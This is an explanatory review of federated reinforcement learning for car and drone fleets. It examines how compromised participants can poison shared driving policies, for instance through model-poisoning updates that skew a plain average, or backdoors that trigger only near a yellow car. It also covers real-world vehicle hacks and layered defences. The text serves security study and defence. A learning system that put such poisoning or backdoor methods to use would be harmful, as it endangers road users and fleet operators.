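# Compromised participants in federated reinforcement learning for fleets of autonomous vehicles and drones

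## How a fleet learns one policy together

Federated reinforcement learning (FRL) trains several machines to act well without collecting their recordings in one place. Each machine, or agent, learns a policy by trial and error in its own surroundings. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into an action, such as how hard a car brakes or which way a drone turns to avoid a mast. Each agent then sends a policy update, which is a list of numbers, to a central computer called the server. The server merges the updates from all agents into one shared policy and sends it back to them.

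Learning by trial and error takes a lot of experience, and Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* that gathering it on real machines can be slow and expensive. Pooling experience across a fleet helps, but raw recordings are often private and costly to transmit. In FRL, each vehicle keeps its recordings and sends the server only a numerical update based on what it learned. One car's update affects how every other car drives, yet the server never sees the driving that produced it. Anyone who controls one car's data, software or messages can therefore influence the whole fleet.

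### One car keeping its distance

Sutton and Barto (2018) define reinforcement learning as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which action is right, so it has to try actions and find out which ones lead to reward, which often comes late.

A car following another along a motorway shows all the parts. In the simulation that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, built, the car reads three numbers every tenth of a second: its own speed, the gap to the car ahead, and the difference between the two speeds. These are its observation. Its action is an acceleration between −3 and +3 metres per second squared. The simulator then moves both cars and returns a reward, a single number with three parts:

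- a penalty if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under seven seconds, which grows without limit as that time approaches zero;
- a bonus for a sensible headway, the time that separates the two cars, with its peak near 1.3 seconds because human drivers on a Californian motorway mostly kept about that distance;
- a small penalty for jerk, meaning abrupt changes of acceleration.

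Suppose the car travels at 25 metres per second, 32.5 metres behind a leader at the same speed. Its headway is 1.3 seconds (ignoring the length of the cars), the gap is not closing, and the reward is about 0.65. If the gap is instead 20 metres and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is four seconds. The penalty is then about 0.56 and the headway bonus 0.38, so the reward falls to about −0.18 before any penalty for jerk.

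A trajectory is one recorded run of observations, actions and rewards. Its total value is the discounted return,

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where τ is the trajectory, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, describes a learner with γ = 0 as myopic, since only the immediate reward counts, and as more farsighted the closer γ comes to 1. Zhu and colleagues used 0.99. With ten steps to the second, a reward one second away keeps 90 per cent of its weight and a reward ten seconds away 37 per cent. This matters for braking. A car that hurries up behind its leader may collect a good headway bonus now and pay for it four seconds later, and only the sum over the whole run connects the two.

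The trained car did well by these measures. Its minimum time to collision was under five seconds in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for the human drivers whose recorded trips the simulation used.

### What the learning maximises

The policy has adjustable parameters, written together as θ. For a given observation s it assigns a probability π(a | s; θ) to each possible action a, so that the car sometimes tries something slightly different from its usual choice. The aim is to find parameters that make the average return as high as possible:

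J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from p(τ | θ)

Here p(τ | θ) is the distribution of trajectories that the policy with parameters θ produces, and E is the average over that distribution. An average can hide the rare events that matter most for safety. If a crash lowers the return by 100 points but happens once in 10,000 trajectories, it lowers J by only 0.01, and a small gain in comfort can outweigh it. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) likewise argues that current FRL designs built around expected return can obscure rare bad outcomes.

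No agent can compute J exactly, so it estimates which way to change θ from a batch of its own trajectories. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimate of a classic algorithm called REINFORCE, which in slightly simplified notation is

g = (1/B) Σₖ [ Σₕ ∇ log π(aₖₕ | sₖₕ; θ) ] × [ R(τₖ) − b ]

B is the number of trajectories in the batch, k indexes the trajectories, and h indexes the steps within each. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to make the action taken more likely. The second bracket is the trajectory's return minus a constant b, such as the average return. Actions therefore become more likely if their trajectory's return was above b and less likely if it was below.

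In a toy example, θ is a single number, the average strength with which the car brakes when the gap is short, and the actual braking varies around θ with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient term is then the actual braking minus θ. In one run the car brakes 1 unit harder than average and earns a return of 3; in another it brakes 1 unit more softly and earns 1. With b = 2, the two runs contribute (+1)(+1) and (−1)(−1), which average to g = +1, so the car should brake harder.

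### One round of federated training

In a fleet, many cars compute such an estimate at once. Fang and colleagues describe a cycle that repeats for as long as training lasts:

1. The server sends the current parameters θ to all agents, or to a selection of them.
2. Each agent drives or flies with that policy and records a batch of trajectories.
3. Each agent i computes its policy update gᵢ from its own batch and sends it to the server. The trajectories stay on board.
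4. The server merges the updates by a formula, the aggregation rule, and changes θ accordingly.

The simplest aggregation rule is the plain average, FedAvg:

θ ← θ + (η/n) (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where n is the number of agents and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

FedAvg comes from federated learning on phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a way to train models on what people type and photograph without uploading that data. In their version, each phone takes several learning steps and returns a complete set of parameters, and the server averages these sets, giving more weight to phones with more data. If every phone takes just one step, averaging parameters gives the same result as averaging gradients. The common starting point in step 1 matters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged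 two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting parameters, the result was poor, but when both networks started from the same parameters, the average was better than either network alone.

*FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) studied drones that steer from a camera image, choose among 25 actions and send in their whole policy. At first, each drone gets back a weighted average of all the drones' parameters that can give its own more weight than the others'. As training goes on, every weight approaches 1/n, where n is the number of drones, so the result approaches a plain average.

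Fan and colleagues proved that, with their method, a fleet of n agents cuts the number of trajectories each agent must collect by a factor proportional to n to the power 2/3, or roughly 4.6 for ten agents. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, tested a harder version of the highway task in simulation. Their cars observe eight numbers (two gaps, three speeds and three accelerations), can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared, and incur a large penalty for a crash. A single learner's policy avoided collisions in 73.45 per cent of the test scenarios, and a policy merged by FedAvg did so in 82.62 per cent. When the server also ran some simulated trajectories of its own to steady the estimates, these rates rose to 89.46 and 100 per cent respectively.

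Learning together does not always produce a better policy. Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Easy Clients*, trained eight simulated wheeled robots to reach a goal among obstacles. On their five main layouts, the shared policy trained with FedAvg reached the goal in 68.7 per cent of attempts, while a robot that trained alone, with a new random arrangement of pillars in every run, did so in 68.8 per cent. The shared policy did better only in unfamiliar rooms, such as a furnished living space, where it succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts against 37.1 per cent for the lone robot. A fleet contributes varied experience, which a single agent can sometimes get from its own training.

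### Why a plain average is fragile

Suppose a fleet has ten of the toy cars described earlier, whose only parameter is braking strength. Nine are honest, and each sends +1 because its data favor braking harder. The tenth sends −19, so the mean is (9 − 19)/10 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fleet's braking strength moves from 2.0 to 1.9, when it should have moved to 2.1. All ten cars now brake more softly at short gaps, although nine had evidence for braking harder.

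Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if a server adds up the incoming updates with any fixed non-zero weights, a single participant can make the result equal any vector. For a plain average, a participant who wants the result U sends n·U minus the sum of all the other updates. With n = 10, U = −1 and nine honest updates of +1, that is −10 − 9 = −19, as above. Adding honest cars does not prevent this, because in a fleet of 100 the attacker can send the required −199 just as easily. To set the result exactly, the attacker must know the other updates, as the proof assumes. An attacker who doesn't know them can still move the mean a long way by sending a large enough number, but cannot choose its exact value.

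An update of −19 among nine of +1 is easy to spot, and robust aggregation relies on this to limit the influence of outliers. But an update need not be extreme, or come from an attacker, to do damage. Tun and colleagues replaced the actions of one of their eight robots with random movements during training, as a crude model of a broken motor. The robot kept learning from its useless experience and reporting the results. Under FedAvg, the fleet's average success rate fell from 68.7 to 55.0 per cent. In the layout with a fixed grid of pillars it fell from 61.4 to 33.6 per cent, while in the empty arena it did not change. Part of the loss in the grid may be due to missing experience rather than harmful updates, since the broken robot was one of only two that trained there, and the fleet lost half of its useful experience of that layout.

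### What changes when there are no labels

Most research on defending federated learning was developed for labelled data, such as pictures paired with the right answer. A labelled picture of a stop sign stays the same whatever the model predicts, so McMahan and colleagues assumed a fixed dataset on each device. But a driving policy affects the data it later learns from, since cars that follow closely record examples of close following. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learning methods for mobile networks, describes the result as a moving target that the classical analyses of federated learning do not capture.

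This can help or hurt a fleet under attack. Once a bad update has weakened every car's braking, honest cars will have more near-misses in the next round, and their updates should move the policy back towards harder braking. That correction depends on the damaged policy still getting cars into situations that expose the fault. As Tun and colleagues remark, a policy can also avoid every collision by keeping the vehicle still. A fleet that has stopped moving records little data that could help it recover.

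Delayed reward also makes the updates noisy. In the REINFORCE formula, the second bracket is one number for the whole trajectory, so a run that ends in a crash counts against every action in it, including the sensible ones. It takes many trajectories to separate the good actions from the bad, and an agent with a small batch will often send an honest update that points in an odd direction. Fan and colleagues warn that attackers can hide malicious updates within this variation, and that defences designed for labelled data fail to stop them. The server also has no labelled answers to check a policy against, so it has to run the policy in a simulator or on a road and observe the results.

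Honest agents also disagree because their surroundings differ. Federated learning on phones has a similar problem, since people type different things. In FRL, the same action can have different consequences, so a gentle turn that is safe in an open yard can cause a collision in a cluttered one. Half of Tun and colleagues' robots trained in an empty arena and had almost nothing left to learn there after about 30 of the 60 rounds, yet FedAvg still gave them half the total weight. Giving more weight to robots that were still improving, especially in hard surroundings, raised average success from 68.7 to 75.5 per cent. That scheme relies on scores that the robots report about themselves, which is reasonable if some robots may be faulty but much less so if some may lie.

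The disagreement gets worse when agents learn locally for longer between merges. In the experiments in *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), half the agents learned in one environment and half in another, and the bias of the merged result grew with the number of local steps. On a standard pole-balancing task, rewards dropped just after a merge when agents took many local steps. A drop in a fleet's performance after a merge therefore does not prove that somebody poisoned it.

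### Separate roads and shared roads

*Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Qi and colleagues, 2021) specifies that in horizontal FRL, the usual form, each agent's action affects only its own environment. The agents have the same kinds of observations and actions. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of autonomous cars that have the same controls but meet different conditions. FRL is easy to confuse with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learners act in one environment and each has to cope with what the others do, as when four cars negotiate a junction. In vertical FRL, which researchers have studied less, agents see different parts of a single environment. Vehicle fleets with a common policy fit the horizontal form.

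This distinction matters for security because a malicious car in FRL can harm cars in other cities without ever going near them. Its influence reaches them through the server, in the next version of the policy. In a shared environment, a malicious car has to be nearby, because it does harm through its actions on the road, such as braking sharply in front of another car.

In real traffic, two cars from one fleet will sometimes follow each other down the same road. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, three cars with learned policies drive in a row between a leader and a follower. If all three run the same damaged policy, none can make up for the one in front braking late.

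## Where vehicle and drone fleets use it

Researchers have used FRL to train cars to keep their distance, brake, change lanes, cross junctions and choose routes. For drones, they have used it for steering, flight planning and sharing out work. Nearly all of this has happened in simulation. None of the FRL systems described below has run in a commercial fleet. The one closest to real traffic learned on three model cars.

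### The first robots and model cars

Tun and colleagues trace FRL to Zhuo and colleagues, whose two agents observed the same situations through different sensors and learned through a shared part of their networks. Two 2019 papers then applied the idea to mobile machines.

*Lifelong Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and Liu, 2019) describes a method meant to let a robot in a new room benefit from what other robots have learned elsewhere. The robot, a small wheeled Turtlebot3, observes laser distances up to four metres and the position of its target, and chooses among a few movements. It trains in one environment until its reward is high and stable, then uploads its network to a cloud server, which merges networks at fixed intervals.

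The server generates a large number of artificial sensor readings, runs every network on them, and trains a new shared network to reproduce a weighted mix of the networks' scores for each action, rather than averaging their parameters. A network gets more weight if its scores differ sharply between actions, which Liu and colleagues treat as confidence. In their example, one network scores five actions 85, 85, 84, 83 and 86, while another scores them 20, 20, 100, 10 and 10. Their formula gives the second network over 99.9 per cent of the weight. The weight does not depend on whether the network's preferred action is a good one, so a malicious robot could dominate the merge with extreme scores.

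In three new simulated rooms, a robot that started from the shared network reached the required score after 55 minutes, 2 hours 18 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes. Some robots that started from a network trained in a single environment were faster in the first room (33 minutes at best), but none was faster in the other two. Liu and colleagues warn that the shared network becomes more cautious as it incorporates more environments, and they recommend using it only as a starting point for each robot's own training. In their only physical test, one Turtlebot crossed an office using a policy from the simulator, and they give no success rate.

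In *Federated Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Liang, Liu and colleagues trained three remote-controlled cars together as they drove around a fenced indoor track. Each car had a laser scanner and a small on-board computer. Every quarter of a second, it measured 60 distances across its front view and chose how far to steer. A PC acted as the server and averaged the cars' networks every two minutes. Every three minutes, each car replaced its own network with the latest average, so anything it had learned since the last merge was lost before reaching the server. The PC also ran a simulated car that could join the fleet as a fourth car. Because the simulated world was larger, the real cars multiplied their distances by 6.67 before feeding them to the policy.

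All the cars began with a policy from the simulator and then learned further on the track. For the test, each drove 50 laps of a harder course. The three real cars had 73 collisions in total when each had learned alone, 53 when they had learned together, and 41 when the simulated car had also been in the fleet. When only the three real cars learned together, one car's collisions fell from 18 to 9, but another's fell only from 31 to 27. Liang and colleagues report one set of laps for each car and method, so chance may account for some of the difference.

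### Lanes, junctions and routes

Later work on cars covers more complicated traffic, but in simulation. In *PALCAS*, Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a system that tells cars on a busy motorway when to change lanes. Its agents are roadside units, computers that each direct all the connected cars on an 800-metre stretch. A unit observes each car's position, speed, acceleration, lane and distance to the exit, as well as the surrounding vehicles and the traffic density in each lane. It can order the car to move left, move right, hold its speed or accelerate by a chosen amount. Three units cover the whole road. Every 2,500 learning steps, they send their parameters to a central server, which averages them, giving more weight to units with more data.

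When connected cars made up 60 per cent of the traffic, 2.45 per cent of them collided under the federated system and 94 per cent reached their exits. When each unit learned alone, 10.00 per cent of the cars collided and 44 per cent reached their exits. Federation may not explain the whole difference, because the federated units also exchanged live traffic statistics and the lone units apparently did not. Reward design affected collisions even more. Without the part of the reward that encourages cars to get into the right lane in good time, the federated system's collision rate rose to 26.32 per cent.

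In *Federated Learning Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Extreme Scenarios*, Zhang, Hou and Ho (2025) simulated a junction where the traffic lights had failed and human drivers pushed through aggressively. One car practised turning left, one going straight on and one turning right. Each observed a grid of 26 by 18 cells around itself, with the speed and steering angle of any vehicle in each cell, and controlled only its own acceleration. A roadside unit averaged the three networks. The merged policy reached a target reward after 4,593 steps, compared with 6,068 for separate policies, and had fewer collisions in all three manoeuvres. Merging too often or too rarely worsened performance. The cars did best when merging every 2,000 steps, or about five times over 10,000 training steps.

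Some fleets share slower decisions. *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (2026) builds on a system in which simulated cars use traffic conditions across the whole road network to choose a road at each junction. Tun and colleagues also mention work on coordinated charging for fleets of electric vehicles. The danger from a malicious agent depends heavily on which decision the fleet shares, since a poisoned braking policy could kill people, while a poisoned routing policy would mostly cause delays and congestion.

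### Drones that share out computing work

Drones can use FRL to learn to steer, as in the camera-based system of Wan and colleagues. *AirFed* (Wang, Raj and Buyya, 2025) instead uses drones as flying computers that process tasks for sensors on the ground. Six simulated drones serve 40 sensors in an area of one square kilometre. Each drone observes its own position, speed, battery and workload, those of its neighbours, and the tasks waiting at the sensors it covers. It controls its horizontal velocity and decides whether to process each incoming task itself or pass it to another drone.

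There is no central server. Each drone collects the network parameters of neighbours with a strong enough radio signal and merges them with its own. It does this about every 33 seconds when hovering and every 17 seconds at its top speed of 20 metres per second. If some neighbours' parameters don't arrive in time, the drone merges those it has received.

Learning together cut the drones' cost from about 0.13 to 0.08 and shortened training from about 70 five-minute episodes to about 40. The cost weights delay and energy use equally, each rescaled from 0 to 1, so it can rank methods but can't be converted into seconds saved. The simulation also provides little evidence about safe flight because its constraints cover speed, battery, radio range and workload, but not obstacles or collisions between drones.

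More than half of that gain depended on how the drones weighted one another. With equal weights, the cost was 0.11. AirFed weights each drone by a reputation score, which combines the share of tasks it finishes on time with the share of parameter exchanges it completes. Each drone calculates its own score and sends it with its parameters. A malicious drone could therefore get full weight for harmful parameters by doing its work properly or by lying about it. Wang and colleagues leave learning under attack to future work.

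### Recognising objects and controlling a vehicle

Federated learning for vehicles often trains perception systems, which learn to recognise things such as pedestrians in camera images, usually from labelled examples. FRL instead trains a control policy, which decides what the vehicle does next. A compromised member can damage either, but a perception system is easier to check because a server can test it on a fixed set of labelled images.

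Federated training of a whole driving system does not have to involve trial and error either. *FedE2E* (2026) combines driving models from several clients by distillation, which means training one network to imitate the outputs of others. After a single exchange with the clients, the combined model matched a centrally trained reference on a score for traffic infractions in simulated driving. In *FLAD*, Xiang, Zhi and colleagues (2025) developed federated training for driving systems based on large language models and built a prototype on NVIDIA Jetson boards, the kind of small computer that Liang and colleagues put in their model cars. The prototype tests whether such hardware can handle the training, but not how a car then behaves in traffic.

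Military interest has so far centred on data and recognition. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that armed forces are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones. According to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, the Swedish company Scaleout and the French company AI Verse plan to combine federated learning with synthetic images to improve systems that detect drones. The article explains that they are doing this because combat footage is often too sensitive to move, too large to send over weak radio links and too slow to label by hand. The article relies on a company statement, and the project concerns computer vision, so it is not evidence that any armed force trains flight control this way.

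Other military projects pool data instead. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine has opened battlefield data to British companies that develop AI for drones. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) describes Enabled Intelligence's plan to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes a multinational trial that included sharing training data for recognising objects on a battlefield. Armies will evidently share sensitive recordings with partners they trust, which weakens the case for federation within an alliance.

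### Learning on the road or before release

A fleet can learn while it works, or it can learn in a simulator and receive a finished policy later. If it learns while it works, a harmful update can take effect before anyone has looked at the result. Liang and colleagues' model cars learned while driving. A merged policy could be steering every car within minutes, and the procedure does not test the policy before the cars download it. AirFed is also designed to keep learning in flight.

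Zhang, Hou and Ho prefer simulation because learning from rare and dangerous situations on real roads would cost too much. Training before release also gives a developer time to test the merged policy and, if necessary, reject it. But simulation removes some reasons to federate. If one company runs all the simulated cars, it already holds their trajectories and has no drivers' recordings to protect or road data to transmit. With simulated training, federation makes sense mainly when several organisations use separate simulators or when real vehicles will keep learning after release.

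### Why federate, and why not

How much bandwidth FRL saves, a common argument for using it, depends on what the vehicle observes. By a rough count, the two networks in each of Liang and colleagues' cars have 82,000 parameters, or 0.33 megabytes at four bytes each. In the two minutes between model merges, a car made 480 decisions, and the distances it observed for them would fill only 0.12 megabytes, so sending the raw observations would have used less bandwidth. Video usually takes up more space than the network, unless the network is also very large, and Xiang and colleagues count transmission among the main burdens of training language models for driving. AirFed compresses what it sends, using up to 16 bits for the parameters that matter most for learning and as few as 4 for others, which reduced traffic over 100 episodes from 1,122 to 511 megabytes per drone.

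Privacy is a stronger reason to use FRL when recordings show where people live and travel, but keeping the recordings private also weakens security. With central training, a malicious vehicle can submit false recordings, but the developer can compare them with those from other cars on the same road, delete the suspicious ones and retrain. In FRL, the server can check only the policy updates.

Rival owners may refuse to share recordings, but Liang and colleagues suggest that several self-driving companies could improve a policy together without revealing their raw data. *Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* (Yang, Lyu and Jamalipour, 2026) proposes a system in which each agent is a company that competes to serve users on the ground with its drones and learns how much computing power and bandwidth to commit to each place. A satellite run by a third party merges the companies' policies.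 Competition gives the companies a reason both to federate and to sabotage one another, so Yang and colleagues add a filter against malicious updates.

Learning on board also helps when radio links are weak or jammed, since a vehicle can keep training while out of contact. The British Army notes that forces in Ukraine have become skilled at blocking the signals between drones and their pilots. Federation still needs a connection at some point, and if the server waits for updates from every member, training can go only as fast as the slowest one. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) lists this delay among the drawbacks of FRL, along with the heavy communication that some of the more effective learning methods require.

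Several experiments report that FRL beats central training, which is surprising because a central learner could in principle use all the same data. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a federated system that had fewer collisions than a central one at roundabouts without traffic lights. At the junction with failed lights, the central learner took 9,841 steps to reach the reward that the three federated cars reached after 4,593. But if each car took its own step every time, as the set-up suggests, the three cars used 13,779 steps of experience in total, more than the central learner.

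In Ibork and colleagues' central system, a single agent directed every car on the motorway at once, which is harder than directing one stretch. Even so, it had a lower average collision rate than the federated system at four of the five traffic mixes tested, the exception being when connected cars made up 60 per cent of traffic. At the lower shares of connected cars, results varied so much between runs that these differences may not be real. The central system was much worse at getting cars to their exits, with a success rate of 40 per cent against the federated system's 94 per cent at the highest share. Neither the junction study nor the motorway study ran a fair test of central training, which would send all the trajectories to one server and train the same kind of policy on them for the same stretches of road.

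## What a compromised vehicle or drone can reach

The harm an attacker can do through a compromised vehicle or drone depends on what they control, what they know about the rest of the fleet, what they want, and how long they keep their access. Security researchers call a set of assumptions about these a threat model. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) attribute much of the confusion about poisoning in federated learning to papers that assume very different attackers.

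### What the attacker controls and knows

Some attackers control only a vehicle's surroundings or its sensors. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) describes how such attackers can place objects in the scene or tamper with the sensors, so that the agent learns from a false picture of the road. An attacker who controls the rewards has more control over what the agent learns, since reversing them teaches the car to repeat its mistakes. In both cases the vehicle's own software still computes the update. An attacker who gets into the training code can skip that computation and send any numbers.

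*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the update itself. It illustrates the difference with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. False data cannot make unmodified software report a gradient of 50 for this function, but an attacker who writes the update can enter 50 directly. Reinforcement learning loosens this limit, because an extremely large reward can produce a very large gradient even in unmodified software, unless the software caps the reward.

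An attacker who controls several vehicles can also split a harmful change among them. Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) warn in *Poster* that each part may then look harmless enough to pass a filter at the server.

Every member of the fleet receives the shared policy, so a malicious agent knows at least that and its own update. Zhang and colleagues assume attackers who also know every agent's trajectories and updates and the aggregation rule, and who can even alter the simulated environments in which the agents train. Demontis and colleagues call full knowledge often unrealistic but useful for showing how bad an attack could get. Without that knowledge, an attacker can estimate everyone else's updates from what their own vehicles would honestly have sent. This estimate gets worse as the agents' surroundings differ more, but *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez,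 Falkouskaya et al., 2025) concludes that such differences also make poisoning easier.

### What the attacker wants, and for how long

An attacker may want to make the policy worse for everyone. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) predicts that the operator will eventually abandon a badly damaged model, which denies its users the service. Milder damage could last longer. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company may settle for a model with 78 to 82 per cent accuracy because it has no way of knowing that the model could have reached 85 per cent.

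Other attackers want the policy to take one wrong action in one situation. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to drive incorrectly only when it meets a yellow car. With a backdoor, the attacker also creates the situation, for instance by putting a yellow sticker on a stop sign. The policy behaves normally otherwise, so the operator has little reason to suspect it.

Honest updates can gradually undo the damage from a single bad one, so the effect of a bad update depends on when it arrives. In very large systems, the server picks only some of the members for each round. If 0.01 per cent of them are malicious and the server picks 50 at random, at least one malicious member takes part in about one round in 200. Cao and Gong (2022) argue in *MPAF* that security depends on the worst case, in which the server picks a malicious member near the end of training and no time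 remains for recovery. For a fleet that keeps learning on the road, every release counts as the end of training, because vehicles drive with whatever the policy is at that moment.

### From one update to a crash

A false update has to get through four steps before it hurts anyone, and a developer can try to stop it at each:

1. The malicious agent sends the update. The server can require a valid signature and limit how large any one update may be.
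2. The server merges it with the others. Robust aggregation can leave it out or reduce its weight.
3. The server releases the merged policy. The developer can first test it in scenarios that the attacker has not seen, then try it on a few vehicles before the rest receive it.
4. A vehicle follows the policy into a dangerous action. A separate safety controller on board can overrule it.

Attacks can do severe damage if nothing stops them. In Zhang and colleagues' highway simulation, three different attacks reduced the no-collision rate under FedAvg from 100 per cent to between 10 and 15 per cent.

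Liu and Papadimitratos have designed a defence with checks at the server and in the car. It protects a world model, a network that predicts how a traffic scene will develop after each action the car might take. A planner then chooses among the predicted futures. A small error in the first moment can grow over several predicted steps until the planner picks a different path, so an update that hardly changes short-range predictions could still cause a crash. The server checks signatures and limits the size of updates, but they stress that a signature proves only where an update came from. The server also runs each update, and then the merged model, through hidden test scenarios. The car compares its earlier predictions with later sensor data. If the two keep disagreeing, a controller that does not use the shared model restricts what the planner can do. They have published the design and a test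 plan, but no results so far.

The tests before release would probably catch a policy that brakes late everywhere, but they could easily miss one that brakes late only beside a yellow car, unless somebody thought to include a yellow car. The on-board controller doesn't depend on anyone guessing the trigger, but it can prevent only the kinds of accident its designers wrote rules for.

Tampering with a vehicle while it drives skips most of these steps. An attacker who feeds false readings to one car's sensors endangers that car and the people around it, but doesn't change the car's policy or affect cars elsewhere. If the car is learning at the time, the false readings also enter its next update, which makes this a poisoning attack.

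An attacker can reach somewhat further with physical objects. Demontis and colleagues describe printed stickers that stopped a robot from grasping objects, though the attacker had no access to its sensors. A similar sticker on a road sign might fool every passing car that uses the fleet's policy, which any member could study to design the sticker. But the attacker still has to put it where the cars drive.

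### How intruders have reached real fleets

Attackers can take over individual cars remotely. In 2015, researchers hacked a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system and interfered with its driving functions, after which Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). A year later, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab operated a Tesla's brakes from 12 miles away, according to Electrek. The conference paper *OVER-THE-AIR* describes unauthorised access to the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot. This attack is the most relevant of the three to FRL, because a car that learned to drive would probably keep its policy and training code on a similar computer.

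A security researcher has also used one car to help reach a whole fleet. In 2017 Jason Hughes combined several flaws in Tesla's network to reach "Mothership", the server that communicates with customers' cars. Slashdot's *The Big Tesla Hack* reports that he used his own car's private network connection in the process. He demonstrated his access by making a car in California move while he was at home in North Carolina. Electrek reports that Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and paid him $50,000.

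Other researchers got in through the company's servers without needing a car. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes a flaw he and Shubham Shah found in November 2024 that let them start, stop, lock, unlock and locate any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers* reports that in early 2026, two researchers found they could open and start any connected car from two manufacturers. The manufacturers have since fixed the flaws. McRae's *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (2026) reports that over a third of software flaws in connected cars come from outside apps, websites and cloud services. A Kaspersky researcher quoted by IT-Online warns that one weakness at a contractor could also expose all of a manufacturer's connected vehicles.

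Drones in a group often trust one another. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk in which Nick Aleks proposed infecting one drone and using its existing connections to attack the others or their control station. Federated reinforcement learning adds another such connection, because the rest of the fleet accepts policy updates from each member.

The research and reporting covered here includes no case of anyone poisoning the learned policy of a real fleet. This is weak evidence of safety, because commercial fleets have had few if any such policies to poison, and a mild attack could be mistaken for ordinary poor performance. Known break-ins show that outsiders can take control of vehicles, and sometimes of the servers that command them. An intruder on the server can send the fleet a harmful policy directly, without having to poison anything.

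### How many agents could be malicious

Experiments on FRL usually make 20 to 30 per cent of the agents malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues found shares of 20 to 50 per cent in earlier work on federated learning, and argue that no attacker could control that many participants in a large working system. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach a quarter of them. They would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, rent a network of hijacked phones, or build one from a flaw in a popular app. They would then need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the keyboard's software changed. Anyone with that much access could make money more easily from bank fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic share at no more than 0.1 per cent for data poisoning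 and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning.

They then tested those shares of malicious participants against a plain average. On a set of handwritten characters, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent. Model poisoning, with a tenth as many malicious participants, lowered it to 73.4 per cent. They call plain averaging highly robust based on such results, which is hard to accept for a vehicle, because a braking policy that lost ten points in the same way would not be fit for the road. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With robust aggregation, such as a cap on the size of each update, accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent in most settings, even when 1 per cent of participants were malicious. However, all of these tests used labelled data, and honest updates vary more in FRL.

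The objection also depends on the size of the fleet. In a fleet of a million cars, 30 per cent is 300,000 cars and 0.01 per cent is 100. But Liang and colleagues use three model cars, and Ibork and colleagues simulate three roadside units that direct traffic, so a single compromised car or unit is a third of the participants. In a group of ten drones, an enemy who captures two and alters their software controls 20 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in small federations, but they have in mind banks and hospitals, which sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. An enemy can gain access much more easily to drones that fly over hostile ground.

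Large fleets are vulnerable in a different way because their vehicles tend to run the same software. Once an attacker has found a flaw in one car, breaking into the next may take almost no extra work. In 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego demonstrated such a flaw in an anti-theft device that dealers had fitted to at least 2.2 million cars. Every device used the same secret key, so cracking it once gave access to all of them, as UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* explains. An attacker still had to stand within about five yards of each car, which the Subaru flaw did not require. The manufacturer has released a fix, but owners must install it through an app, and many do not know that their car has the device. Slow repairs of this kind could leave 20 or 30 per cent of a fleet open to attack for months.

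A shared flaw could expose most of a fleet, and robust aggregation would then fail too, because it relies on an honest majority. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), which proposes a system for detecting attacks on cars, names this as the remaining risk in its own federated training and recommends watching for changes in performance across the whole fleet. However, many widely reported flaws would not help an attacker poison a policy. For example, someone who can unlock a car's doors cannot necessarily change its training code or sign an update in its name.

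### Fake vehicles

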